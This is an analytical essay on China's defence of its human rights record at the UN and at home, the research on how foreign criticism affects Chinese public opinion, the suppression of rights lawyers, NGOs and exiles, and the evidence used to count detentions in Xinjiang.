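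The UN resolutions on Iran have not done much for Iranians. Canada's own mission called 2026 a devastating year for them, with intense repression and war. But the resolutions keep Iran's record on the agenda every autumn, which campaigners have not achieved for China. In August 2026 the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders complained that Chinese officials had faced no serious scrutiny at the UN in the four years since the Xinjiang assessment.

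Campaigners could get that scrutiny if some of China's supporters abstained, even if none became critics. The 2022 motion to debate Xinjiang would have passed if three of the governments that voted against it had abstained, as most of those governments did when the Council voted on Russia the next day.

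## The sovereignty argument, abroad and at home

Since 1991 Chinese diplomats have argued that each country must decide for itself how to protect its people's rights, and that foreigners who interfere usually have other motives. This gives governments that vote with Beijing at the UN the public reason they need. Inside China, the Communist Party uses the same argument to persuade citizens that foreign critics are attacking their country.

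### Beijing's case

China's sovereignty argument starts with the century after the first Opium War of 1839–42, when foreign powers seized Chinese territory and ran their own courts on Chinese soil while their governments talked about law and civilisation. In *Human Rights in China* (1991), its first white paper on the subject, China's State Council Information Office wrote that people in old China had no human rights to speak of. On this view, a people under foreign rule cannot protect any of its rights, so the right to national independence has to come before the others.

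Subsistence comes next, because a vote is of little use to someone who is starving. Here the government can point to the World Bank's count that close to 800 million Chinese people escaped extreme poverty in about four decades. A foreign critic who looks only at elections, courts and newspapers leaves out one of the largest improvements in living conditions in history.

Chinese officials defend their policies in Xinjiang as protection of the right to life. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, in south-western China, and in May bombers killed 39 at a market in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital. Officials say vocational training and "deradicalisation" stopped the attacks and that Western governments that fought their own wars on terror have no standing to object.

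The complaint about double standards extends well beyond terrorism. Zhang and Buzan, in *China and the Global Reach of Human Rights*, describe how Beijing began publishing reports on human rights in the United States in 1998, in response to the State Department's annual reports on other countries. In its report for 2001, it accused Washington of acting as "a world judge of human rights". The United States has never ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which China ratified in 2001. The People's Republic also took no part in negotiating that covenant or its companion on civil and political rights, because it had no seat at the UN until 1971.

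Much of this is true, but it supports less than Beijing claims. The fall in poverty is a good reason to count economic rights when judging China, but not to ignore other rights. The history explains why many Chinese people distrust foreign pressure, but it has no bearing on whether a particular prisoner had a fair trial.

### From the White Paper to Vienna

The White Paper was the first official document of the People's Republic to recognise human rights explicitly, according to Kinzelbach, who thinks it still defines Chinese human rights diplomacy. The White Paper praised the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and admitted that China had "much room for improvement". But it also said that human rights fall "by and large within the sovereignty of each country", and that nobody should judge a country by another's model or without regard to its history.

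This replaced a common standard with a comparison between China and its own past, which nearly always favours the government. The US State Department, in its *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1991*, objected that Beijing wanted economic development to be the main measure of progress. Beijing broke its own rule, however, by comparing China's imprisonment rate of 0.99 per thousand people with a rate of 4.13 in an unnamed Western country. It also declared that China had no political prisoners, on the grounds that people convicted of "counter-revolutionary" offences had endangered state security. If the term "political prisoner" is defined by the government's criminal law, no foreign evidence can show that China has any.

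Beijing used the sovereignty argument more bluntly against the UN Sub-Commission's resolution on Tibet that year. In a reply reprinted in the Tibet Justice Center's *Legal Materials on Tibet*, it called the resolution interference in China's internal affairs and part of a conspiracy to split the country.

By 1993 it had company. Asian governments met in Bangkok that spring to prepare for a world conference on human rights, and they adopted the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993). They accepted that human rights are universal and that "no violation of human rights can be justified". They then added conditions that made violations harder to pursue:

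- Governments should bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion.
- Donors should not make development aid depend on human rights.
- Victims should seek remedies mainly through their own country's institutions.
- The main obstacles to development lie in the world economy, and so largely outside the countries concerned.

The argument China had used to defend itself after Tiananmen was now a regional position. The declaration also sent victims back to the institutions that had failed them, and the boomerang pattern begins with that kind of failure.

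But the governments in Bangkok did not object to all foreign criticism. In the same text, they condemned apartheid and demanded an end to Israeli violations in occupied territory. China had made similar criticisms for decades. Zhang and Buzan recall its condemnation of South Africa's racist government and Mao Zedong's 1963 statement supporting black Americans. Mao's statement would have violated non-interference if that principle forbade comment on how another state treats its own citizens.

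Some Asian campaigners disagreed with these governments. Before the governments issued their declaration, Asian non-governmental organisations said that international solidarity "cannot be considered to be an encroachment" on sovereignty, according to the Australian newspaper Green Left. In *Our Common Humanity*, the Asian Human Rights Charter published by HURIGHTS OSAKA (1998), campaigners called "Asian Values" a thin disguise for authoritarianism.

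The world conference met in Vienna in June 1993 and took the Bangkok text into account, according to the preamble of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993). Governments kept the phrase about national and regional particularities, but in a subordinate clause. The main clause gives every state the duty to protect all human rights, "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". China joined the consensus, though this wording gives it less than is suggested by scholars, cited by Zhang and Buzan, who called China "a big winner" at Vienna.

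### Beijing's own initiatives at the UN

For the next two decades Chinese diplomats mostly tried to stop resolutions that other governments had written, but under Xi Jinping they began to write their own. In March 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted China's resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights by 28 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 17 members abstaining.

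The resolution encourages governments to talk to each other and to offer training and technical help to states that ask for it. It also includes Xi's phrase about building a "community of shared future for human beings". None of this is objectionable in itself, and a state that lacks trained judges may well benefit. But the resolution makes willingness to cooperate with other governments the standard for judging a government, and it offers little to a victim whose government refuses. It abolished no existing procedure, so the Council could still investigate, but it gave Beijing agreed UN language to quote against investigations.

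At home, officials meanwhile described their policy as "people-centred". *Seeking Happiness for People* (2019), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office, puts its chapters on this approach and on living standards before its chapter on ensuring that people enjoy their rights. A government can meet a people-centred standard by raising average incomes even if it jails a few thousand critics, whereas a standard centred on each person would count each of those jailings against the government.

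In September 2025, Xi put forward his Global Governance Initiative, which has five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. China applied them to human rights in a statement it delivered to the Council for 60 countries on 24 March 2026. According to Xinhua's *China calls for improved global human rights governance* (2026), the statement called for non-interference, equal application of international law, a stronger voice for developing countries and more prominence for the right to development. CGTN's *Chinese envoy calls for improving global human rights governance* (2026) reported that at the Council that September, China again called for human rights governance guided by the Initiative.

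These proposals concern what the UN's human rights bodies discuss, who has influence in them and what they spend money on. Some are old; the governments in Bangkok had already asked for more staff from developing countries in the UN's human rights secretariat, which was a fair request. But giving development a larger share of time and money would leave less for investigating abuses, unless governments also increased the budget.

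Xinhua counts more than 150 countries and international organisations as supporters of the Initiative. The list of 60 countries is a better guide to how many will join China in applying it to human rights.

In its October 2026 statement on behalf of 28 countries, China went further and accused its critics of violating human rights themselves. Its ambassador argued that "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that the Security Council has not approved, violate the rights to life, health, development and education. Xinhua reports that he also described tariffs as a growing form of coercion and demanded that Western countries lift all such measures immediately and unconditionally.

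Broad sanctions can do this kind of harm, because banks that fear penalties may refuse even payments for medicine that the sanctions allow. But a demand to lift every measure treats an embargo on a whole economy the same as a travel ban on one official. It would also be awkward for Beijing to apply consistently, since China has itself restricted imports of Norwegian salmon and Australian barley.

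### The reply from human rights law

Beijing's legal argument rests on the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. But the Charter also commits members to promote human rights and to cooperate with the UN in doing so. A government that ratifies a human rights treaty also agrees that other parties may ask whether it is complying. China ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, so torture in a Chinese prison is no longer solely a domestic matter.

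Criticism is not intervention in the legal sense. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercion on matters that a state is entitled to decide freely. The court did not consider the American trade embargo a breach of this rule, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. The ruling makes it hard to argue that sanctions are always illegal, and even harder to argue that a UN debate is illegal.

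The development argument has a firmer legal basis, but only for some rights. Under the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, a state may make progress gradually, as its resources allow. The covenant on civil and political rights has no such clause, and the torture convention accepts no justification for torture, including war and public emergency. The difference makes practical sense because a poor country may be unable to afford hospitals, but it doesn't need money to refrain from imprisoning a writer.

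Subsistence and free speech can also depend on each other. By most estimates, tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959–61, while local officials reported false harvest figures and no newspaper could contradict them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press and a political opposition help prevent famines because they make such disasters impossible to hide. China's growth since 1978 shows that a country can become much richer without either, but not that its people's subsistence is safe without them.

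The law lets a government detain terrorism suspects and restrict some rights, as long as each measure is necessary, proportionate and based on what the person has done. Xinjiang's 2017 rules listed face veils and some beards as signs of extremism, and OHCHR's 2022 assessment criticised such definitions as vague. Even if the camps reduced attacks, that would not justify detaining people who had planned none.

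The reply is weakest on free speech and fair trials. Because China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, critics have to rely on the Universal Declaration, which is not a treaty, and on general international law. Their only good answer to the charge of double standards is to apply the same rules to friendly governments.

### What the *People's Daily* tells its readers

Legal arguments reach few Chinese citizens, but *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) found that the Chinese government often publicizes foreign criticism of its human rights record. Many scholars have assumed that an authoritarian government would censor such criticism, because in the spiral model it works partly by making people at home more dissatisfied with their government.

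He collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, from mild criticism to sanctions, and checked whether the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, had reported each one. It had reported 228, or about 17 per cent. After Tiananmen, someone who read only that newspaper would have come across about nine instances a year.

The choice of stories was far from random. The comparisons in this table come from the fuller analysis by Gruffydd-Jones (2022), in *Hostile Forces*.

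| Foreign pressure | Compared with | Coverage in the *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | Other Western countries | More than twice as likely |
| About a known government policy | A specific abuse | Almost four times as likely |
| About human rights in general | A specific abuse | More than twice as likely |
| About Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong or similar regions | Other topics | Almost twice as likely |
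| From the United States, within 28 days of a US–China crisis | Other times | More than five times as much |
| From the United States, within 28 days of a visit there by Chinese leaders | Other times | Little more than a third as much |

The newspaper almost never reported criticism from non-Western countries. In 2009, after deadly ethnic violence in Ürümqi, Turkish ministers called the Chinese crackdown genocide. The Turks were Muslims with no history of colonising China, so it would have been hard to dismiss them as Western imperialists. Chinese state media ignored them and attacked the French and American press instead.

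Editors may have published the criticism simply because they knew readers like conflict with America. Gruffydd-Jones partly accounted for this by controlling for whether the *New York Times* had covered each story, since prominent criticism was almost twice as likely to appear in the *People's Daily*. He also found cases that commercial motives don't explain well. In 2015, for example, Chinese state media widely covered a Human Rights Watch report that the foreign press had barely noticed.

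He predicted more coverage of foreign criticism whenever nationalist feeling ran high, but he found no increase after war anniversaries or disputes with Japan. Coverage rose only during disputes with the United States, which did most of the criticising. His database relies on English-language sources, so it probably misses much of the criticism from elsewhere.

Publicity may harm prisoners. Among 1,199 Chinese political prisoners whose release is on record, those whose arrest the *People's Daily* had reported were about half as likely to have been released on bail without a trial. Officials may find it harder to back down after a public campaign against someone. But they may equally publicise only the cases they have already decided to take to court. Gruffydd-Jones does not present the comparison as a rigorous test.

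### An experiment on women's rights

Editors might print American criticism because it is harmless to the Party or because it helps the Party. To find out which, Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. He could not safely ask them about torture or Tibet, so he asked about women's rights, which people in China could discuss fairly freely.

He divided respondents at random into three groups. One read that an American spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and told the government to improve them. Another read the same words attributed to a spokeswoman for the African Union. The control group read nothing. He then asked everyone whether women's rights in China were good enough, and whether they would sign a petition to improve them.

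After reading the American criticism, people were 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that women's rights were not good enough, and 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign. The African Union's criticism made no difference. For comparison, the gap between men and women on the first question was about 12 points.

Gruffydd-Jones explains the result through national pride. Most people want to think well of their country. If criticism looks like a rival's attempt to humiliate it, they stop thinking about the women concerned and look for reasons why China is in the right. The effect was larger among people who were prouder of China and among those who distrusted American policy towards it. It was also larger among people who liked the United States, so general anti-Americanism does not explain it.

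Near the end of the survey, he added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed China's government and not its people, and the backlash disappeared. This test is weaker because respondents were answering the question for a second time. But he got a similar result in 2018 with 1,211 new respondents, some of whom read from the start that American officials blamed only the leaders.

The second experiment was more realistic. Respondents read a news story, in the style of the state news agency Xinhua, about the closure of a fictional women's centre. The story alone slightly raised the share who said women's rights were not good enough, to 47.7 per cent from 40.4 per cent among those who had not read about the closure. When the story also included American demands to reopen the centre, respondents were 9.5 percentage points less likely to "like" an activist group's post about it and 12.4 points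 less likely to choose a women's group for a donation. If the centre had "Tibet" in its name, American pressure reduced support even more.

So people became more critical of their government when they learned of an abuse, but less critical when they learned of American pressure over it. Censors tend to allow reports of such pressure while withholding news of the abuses themselves. But in the week after the Tiananmen killings, when foreign statements contained new information about what the army had done, the *People's Daily* was about a sixth as likely as usual to report foreign pressure.

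Propaganda fails when people can check it for themselves. Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants interviewed 170 people in an eastern Chinese city in 2016, 40 of them about air pollution. Most of those 40 thought foreign criticism of China's air was justified, whether it came from Americans or the UN. In 2012, when a state newspaper told the US embassy to stop publishing its readings of Beijing's smog, many internet users sided with the embassy. "Do you think people are blind?" one asked the paper. Few Chinese citizens can check claims about prisons in Xinjiang by looking for themselves.

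### Before and after Obama met the Dalai Lama

People may react differently to a sentence in a survey than to a real event that competes with other news. On 16 July 2011, President Barack Obama received the Dalai Lama at the White House, after announcing the meeting only the night before. Chinese newspapers denounced it on their front pages the next morning. The research firm Asian Barometer happened to be running a national survey in China at the time, so Gruffydd-Jones could compare responses from 1,539 people interviewed in the five days before and after the news.

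Respondents' average rating of how democratic China was, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 6.64 to 7.2. Among those who said they preferred democracy, the share who thought China undemocratic fell from 9.83 to 4.95 per cent. The change was concentrated among the most patriotic respondents.

Interviewers may have reached different sorts of people on different days, so he adjusted for age, education, province and other traits. The two groups also rated democracy in Japan and India almost identically, which suggests they were comparable. He then repeated the analysis for 20 dates in July, and the jump was largest on the day the news broke. An attack in the Xinjiang city of Hotan on 18 July reached the newspapers too late to explain the jump.

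The effect disappeared within four or five days. While it lasted, respondents also gave more positive answers about corruption, the economy and access to food, although the meeting had told them nothing new about these subjects. They seem to have been defending China in general rather than changing their minds about how it is governed. A government would need such incidents regularly to get a lasting benefit.

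### Evidence from other countries, and the problem of honest answers

Studies of many countries suggest the opposite. Gruffydd-Jones cites David Davis and colleagues and Jacob Ausderan, who found that after foreign shaming, citizens became less likely to believe that their government respected human rights. These findings can both be right, because people in a country with a freer press hear the details of an abuse from several sources, including domestic opposition politicians. In Turkey, Nikolay Marinov found that foreign criticism of the country's democracy lowered people's opinion of their freedoms only if politicians from their own party supported the criticism. China has no legal opposition that could support such criticism.

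But the backlash doesn't depend on censorship. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit studied Israel, which has a lively press. After the EU decided in 2015 to label goods from Israeli settlements, Israelis became more hostile to Europe and more supportive of hardline policies.

People surveyed in China may also be afraid to answer honestly. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested this in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019). They gave respondents lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single one. Support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Polls in which almost 90 per cent of Chinese people say that their country respects human rights are therefore poor evidence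 of what they believe.

Experiments are less vulnerable, because they compare two groups under the same government. If people exaggerate their satisfaction by the same amount in both, the exaggeration cancels out:

difference in answers = difference in belief + difference in exaggeration

The last term is a problem only if foreign criticism makes people more careful. Political news can have this effect. Jiang Junyan and Yang Dali found that Shanghai residents expressed more support for the central government after a purge of corrupt city officials in 2006, and attributed the increase to fear.

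Gruffydd-Jones looked for signs of the same thing. After the Dalai Lama meeting, people were no more likely to refuse questions about democracy, and no less likely to admit joining collective action such as protests. In the 2018 experiment, almost 70 per cent of the control group were willing to "like" a post that criticised the authorities. These checks make fear an unlikely explanation, but they cannot exclude a milder motive, such as wanting to sound loyal when foreigners criticise China. He argues that such insincerity would matter little in practice, since officials who monitor public opinion see the same show of support either way. But it would matter to campaigners, because people who only pretend to be satisfied may stop pretending when it becomes safe.

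Researchers will find it hard to settle the question because the July 2011 survey was one of the last in which a foreign firm could openly ask people in China how democratic their country was.

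## How campaigners were cut off from people inside China

Foreign campaigners lost most of their partners in China in the same years that foreign polling firms lost access to its citizens. The boomerang pattern depends on people inside the country who can send evidence abroad and then use the pressure that comes back, for example by holding officials to a promise made to foreigners. The number of such people in China grew in the 2000s. The authorities have since jailed or silenced many of them, put foreign organisations under police supervision and pursued critics who went abroad.

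### Rights lawyers and the arrests of July 2015

From about 2003, a loose movement of lawyers, journalists and activists began using China's constitution and courts against local officials. They fought land seizures and forced evictions, and publicised their cases online when censorship was lighter. Police harassed and sometimes detained them, and some lost the right to practise. But one lawyer told Human Rights Watch that they had "some limited space" then and were building contacts abroad.

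Xi Jinping became Party leader in November 2012, and in 2014 police began arresting prominent rights lawyers. In July 2015 they rounded up about 300 lawyers, legal assistants and activists across the country in the 709 crackdown, named after the date 9 July. They held some in secret for months and tortured them. Human Rights Watch counts ten people imprisoned, while Human Rights in China's *10 Years After the 709 Crackdown, Lawyers Face Ongoing Repression* (2025) reports 16 convictions. Courts suspended some of the sentences, which may explain the difference.

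Officials then made it hard to rebuild such a movement. Under rules revised in 2016 and 2018, law firms must stop their lawyers from collecting signatures or unfurling banners if officials consider this a threat to national security. By mid-2019 every firm had set up a Party cell or a similar arrangement. In politically sensitive cases, the government increasingly supplies the defence lawyer. A rights lawyer told Human Rights Watch that these appointees persuade defendants to plead guilty and try to keep journalists and human rights organisations from learning about the case. A defence lawyer may be the only outsider who sees a political prisoner, so when the government chooses that lawyer, foreign campaigners can lose both their source and the person who could use their support in court.

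Contact with foreigners also became dangerous. Yu Wensheng, who had represented some of the lawyers arrested in 2015, and his wife, Xu Yan, went to prison for trying to meet EU officials. A Beijing lawyer with no connection to the movement received a warning after watching films at the American and Canadian embassies. This lawyer, who began practising in 2015, had never heard of Xu Zhiyong, one of the movement's leading figures.

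### Foreign organisations under police supervision

In January 2017 a new law put the police in charge of foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The civil affairs ministry, which supervises domestic charities, had been responsible for them until then. According to the translation published by ChinaFile, an online magazine, a foreign organisation that wants an office in mainland China must:

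- work in a permitted field, such as the economy, education, science, health, environmental protection or disaster relief;
- find a government department or another approved body to sponsor and supervise it;
- register with the police, at national or provincial level;
- submit its plans and budget for each coming year.

An organisation without an office can run a project for up to a year if an officially recognised Chinese partner files the details with the police. The law bans "political activities" but does not define them. Police who suspect a violation may enter an organisation's premises, question its contacts, copy its files and seize its property.

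Nobody in mainland China may accept money from a foreign organisation that has neither registered nor filed a project. This cuts Chinese rights groups off from their natural donors, foreign human rights organisations, because no government department is likely to sponsor such an organisation. Departments hesitate to sponsor even harmless applicants. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that they worry about liability for a foreign organisation's activities, and that the law leaves their duties and deadlines vague. Domestic groups also face informal bans on work in advocacy, labour, gender, religion and ethnic minority affairs, according to ICNL, which studies laws on non-profit organisations.

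Even so, the number of foreign NGO offices has grown steadily. Li (2020) reported the figures for 2017 to 2019 from official sources in the state newspaper China Daily. The 2022 figure comes from *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (Batke, 2022), and the latest comes from Morgan Lewis.

| Date | Registered offices of foreign NGOs |
|---|---|
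| End of 2017 | 305 |
| End of 2018 | 441 |
| End of 2019 | 524 |
| June 2022 | 611 |
| March 2026 | 728 |

Most of this growth does not help human rights campaigners. ChinaFile (2021) found that trade and industry groups made up half of the registered organisations. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People* found that the largest fields of work in 2012 were the environment, health and education. By 2022 trade and international relations were the top two, the environment had dropped to seventh, and no foreign organisation in China specialised in human rights, a subject that officials had once tolerated in a grey zone. The shift is large, though the comparison is rough because no complete register existed in 2012.

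Officials still compete to attract organisations they consider useful. Since January 2026 the Lin-gang development zone in Shanghai has been able to sponsor economic and technology groups itself, and it refunds half of certain costs.

### Beijing's reasons for the controls

In 2016 the Ministry of Public Security said the arrested lawyers had "seriously disrupted social order" and profited from their cases. Officials defended the law on foreign NGOs as a national security measure, and experts quoted by Li said it ended decades of very relaxed policies. In a chapter of Ismangil, van der Schaaf and Deklerck's *Shifting Power and Human Rights Diplomacy* (2020), Joshua Rosenzweig of Amnesty International links the controls to fear of "colour revolutions", the uprisings that brought down governments in countries such as Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004.

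This fear had some basis, because American and European donors had financed election monitors and activist groups in both countries. Other governments, including India's, also restrict foreign money for political work. But a government can control foreign funding without imprisoning a couple for trying to meet diplomats. The fear of foreign-backed revolution also does not explain why police stopped citizens from speaking to the UN, of which China is a member.

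### Keeping critics away from the UN

In the summer of 2013 the activist Cao Shunli staged a two-month sit-in outside the foreign ministry in Beijing. She wanted citizens to have a say in the report China was preparing for its review by the UN Human Rights Council. That September she disappeared at Beijing airport on her way to a training course in Geneva, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Weeks later the authorities confirmed that they were holding her on a charge of "picking quarrels and making trouble". Her health collapsed in detention, reportedly without adequate treatment, and she died in March 2014. China later told the Council that she was "by no means a human rights defender" and has said that nobody suffers reprisals for lawful activities. A decade after her death, the UN human rights office reported that Chinese human rights defenders' participation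 in UN work had dropped to a record low.

Exiles and foreign groups can speak for people inside China, but an organisation needs UN accreditation to address the Council. A committee of 19 governments reviews applications. Any member can delay a decision until the next session by asking the applicant a question. Viana David (2025), in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, counted 747 Chinese questions between 2020 and 2024. These contributed to 566 delays, or 19 per cent of all delays, and no government used the tactic more. The committee meets only twice a year, and at least 15 of the organisations that China questioned had been waiting for seven years or more.

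Many of these applicants had nothing to do with human rights in China. Beijing asked a bicycle industry association for its position on Taiwan, for example, and delayed a Pakistani anti-poverty group's application over references to Taiwan on its website. But the Uyghur Human Rights Project, based in Washington, has been waiting for accreditation since 2022, and as of April 2025 no Uyghur rights organisation had it. Such groups can still send written reports to UN experts or use an accredited organisation's speaking time, as Tibetan activists have done.

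Beijing also sends its own organisations, which diplomats call GONGOs (government-organised NGOs). The United States and Britain have delayed several Chinese applications by asking about the applicants' independence. ICIJ found that 59 of the 106 accredited organisations it examined from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Viana David used broader criteria, such as a commitment to Party leadership in an organisation's statutes, and concluded that nearly all the accredited groups based in China appeared to be GONGOs.

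These groups made five statements at the Council in 2018 and 82 in 2024. The 2024 total was only about one in 25 of all NGO statements, too few to drown out other speakers over a whole year. The groups matter more when the subject is China and speaking slots are scarce. At a 2024 session on China's record, more than half the NGOs with a speaking slot were pro-government, according to AFP's *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics*. GONGOs also send written evidence to UN committees. In 2023, GONGOs and apparent GONGOs sent 44 of the 89 submissions for China's review on economic, social and cultural rights.

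Some of their members also watch the critics. In March 2024 fifteen activists arranged to meet Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, at ISHR's office near the UN complex, because several of them no longer dared to enter the complex. Minutes before he was due, four uninvited people arrived and said they belonged to the "Guangdong Human Rights Association". ISHR identified one of them as a university official and Party branch secretary. When ICIJ telephoned her, she said she could not remember whether she had been there.

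### Pressure on exiles

Chinese police can put pressure on activists abroad through their families in China. Human Rights in China (2026) reported that in late 2026 at least three members of a chat group organising a vigil in Melbourne for a food delivery rider said Chinese police had questioned them or their parents. Jiang Fuzhen, a democracy activist who lives in the Netherlands, said the authorities had twice stopped his partner from leaving China. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* also describes officials pressuring visitors to Xinjiang to monitor activists and Uyghur language schools in Australia.

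Hong Kong was a safe base close to the mainland for many campaigners until 2020, when a national security law made "collusion" with foreign forces a crime. Between July 2023 and July 2025, Hong Kong police offered rewards of up to HK$1 million (about US$128,000) for help in arresting 34 activists abroad. The United States, Britain and other countries had suspended their extradition treaties with Hong Kong, so the police were unlikely to catch anyone in those countries. But a bounty makes it dangerous for an activist to visit a country friendly to China, and it puts relatives at risk. In 2025 prosecutors charged the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in Washington, after he tried to withdraw money from an insurance policy in her name.

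Nobody knows how many exiles have experienced such pressure. In a 2021 survey by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, almost three-quarters of 72 Uyghurs in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region said they had faced threats or harassment online. The true share could be lower, because people with a threat to report had more reason to respond, or higher, because the most frightened may have stayed away. ISHR's *UN experts* describes at least 150 cases that UN experts have raised with governments, but these involve several South-East Asian states as well as China. By October 2026, according to ISHR, more than 130 UN experts had jointly called on governments to respond.

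Counts of incidents also miss people who give up campaigning before anyone threatens them. The legal scholar Eva Pils, writing in Ismangil and colleagues, argues that repression abroad depends even more than repression at home on people guessing Beijing's limits and staying well inside them. An exile who stops calling home to protect her family may keep campaigning, but she no longer hears what is happening there.

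### The American funding cuts of 2025

Campaigners also lost much of their money in 2025 because of the Trump administration, which froze most foreign aid in January and later cancelled many human rights grants. It also withheld funds from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation financed by Congress that supports many Chinese, Tibetan and Uyghur groups. The foundation suspended grants, sued and recovered part of its money.

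In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Asia. Radio Free Asia laid off most of its staff and stopped producing news at the end of October, though it resumed some broadcasts to China early in 2026. Its Uyghur service had been among the first to report the mass detentions in Xinjiang, partly by calling local officials and police stations. Few other newsrooms have reporters who speak Uyghur and have the contacts to do this.

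The cuts cannot explain why campaigns failed in earlier decades, but they showed how heavily the network depended on the US government. That dependence had also made it easier for Beijing to portray the network's members as American agents.

### What exiles and satellites can replace

Campaigners have found other ways to get information out of China. Leaked police files and satellite images exposed the camps in Xinjiang. Human Rights in China reported that in 2026 researchers used satellite images to identify cleared villages and a new road near the site of a huge dam in Tibet. The organisation also published a study, based on 1,191 survey responses, of how Chinese teenagers had learned about the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns. Dissidents abroad can also get messages into China. In August 2025 Qi Hong, who had fled to Britain, remotely switched on a projector he had left in a Chongqing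 hotel room and displayed anti-Party slogans on a nearby building.

People who can press officials to comply are much harder to replace. A satellite image can show that a village has disappeared, but not whether its residents agreed to leave or received fair compensation. If they did not, somebody has to bring a claim, appeal if a court rejects it and protest if officials ignore a favourable ruling. Exiles can remind Beijing that it ratified the convention against torture, but they cannot go into a Chinese court and ask a judge to exclude a forced confession. On the four-level scale, exiles can help to win words and tactical concessions, but lasting changes in practice require people who will notice what a local police station does after foreigners stop paying attention.

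### Would partners have made the difference?

If campaigns failed because they had no partners in China, they should have done better before 2013, when they still had them. Chinese activists did win some changes in those years. In 2003 a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, died after a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre for people without local residence papers. A newspaper exposed his death, and three legal scholars, including Xu Zhiyong, petitioned the legislature. Within months the government abolished that form of detention. The activists succeeded without foreign sanctions, on an issue that did not threaten the Party's rule.

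Activists who challenged the Party's power or built an organisation did much worse. In 2009 the authorities closed Xu's legal aid group after accusing it of evading tax on income that included a grant from Yale University. That December a court sentenced Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison, largely for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. His case had everything the boomerang pattern requires, including well-informed supporters abroad, and he won a Nobel Prize, but he still died in custody in 2017.

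But this period is not a fair test, because foreign pressure was weak while the domestic movement was strong.

| Period | Pressure from foreign governments | Partners inside China |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–2000 | Strong: sanctions, yearly votes on trade status, UN resolutions | Few: police had broken up the democracy movement |
| 2003–2013 | Weak: mostly private talks on human rights | Many lawyers, activists and journalists |
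| Since 2017 | Stronger again: sanctions and import bans over Xinjiang | Very few who can work openly |

Rosenzweig explains that Western governments came to prefer private talks partly because China's civil society was growing and seemed likely to change the country from below. In his view, this growth provoked the crackdown, because Party leaders saw an independent movement that could demand justice as a danger to their rule. If he is right, the lack of partners inside China results partly from the same determination to keep power that makes Beijing resist foreign pressure, so it is not a completely separate cause of failure.

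The 2015 arrests also show that information and attention are not enough. Several governments, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the UN Committee against Torture took up the lawyers' cases, according to a joint statement published by Freedom House, but Beijing ignored them.

The campaign against Argentina's junta succeeded even though the junta attacked its critics more brutally than China's leaders have. In December 1977 its forces abducted and killed three founders of the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who were searching for their missing children, but the other mothers kept marching. China's leaders control their critics far more tightly than the junta did, and they need much less from foreign governments that could be withheld.

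## The Xinjiang campaign and what it changed

Researchers studying Xinjiang after 2017 had almost no independent lawyers, journalists or activists there to ask, so they worked from refugees' testimony, satellite images, government tenders and leaked police files. Campaigners used this evidence to persuade Western governments to impose sanctions and the US Congress to ban imports from the entire region.

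### Counting the detained

The Chinese government has never published the number of people it sent to the camps. The usual estimate, one million, became widely known in August 2018, when a UN committee on racial discrimination said it had "many credible reports" of that many Uyghurs in camps. The committee did not name its sources, as ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang's Camps Come From?* (2019) points out, but researchers had by then reached similar numbers in two ways.

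The Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders interviewed eight Uyghurs from different villages in southern Xinjiang. By their accounts, about one villager in ten was in a camp. If that rate held for all of China's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, about 1.1 million would have been detained. But eight villages are a tiny sample, and the police probably detained a larger share of people in the south than elsewhere.

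Adrian Zenz, one of the researchers Beijing later sanctioned, based his estimate of the number of detainees on a table that a Uyghur exile television station attributed to Chinese security officials. It listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in early 2018. He estimated the numbers for the missing counties and arrived at a total of just over a million, or more than one in ten Uyghur and Kazakh adults. Nobody outside China could authenticate the table. Zenz also collected official tenders for razor wire, watchtowers and surveillance systems. These showed that local governments were building guarded camps, but they didn't show how many people the camps held.

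Journalists at BuzzFeed News noticed that Baidu, a Chinese mapping service, had blanked out many sensitive sites. They looked up the same places in other satellite images and found more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. In 2021 they measured the buildings and applied China's own prison construction standards. They concluded that Xinjiang had room to detain just over a million people at once, though some camps may have been half empty and others overcrowded.

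The Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers in two counties, allowed a more direct check in 2022. Zenz calculated from the records of one county, Konasheher, that more than 12 per cent of Uyghur and other minority adults were in camps or prisons in 2017–18. Konasheher is in the heavily Uyghur south, so the share for the whole region was probably lower.

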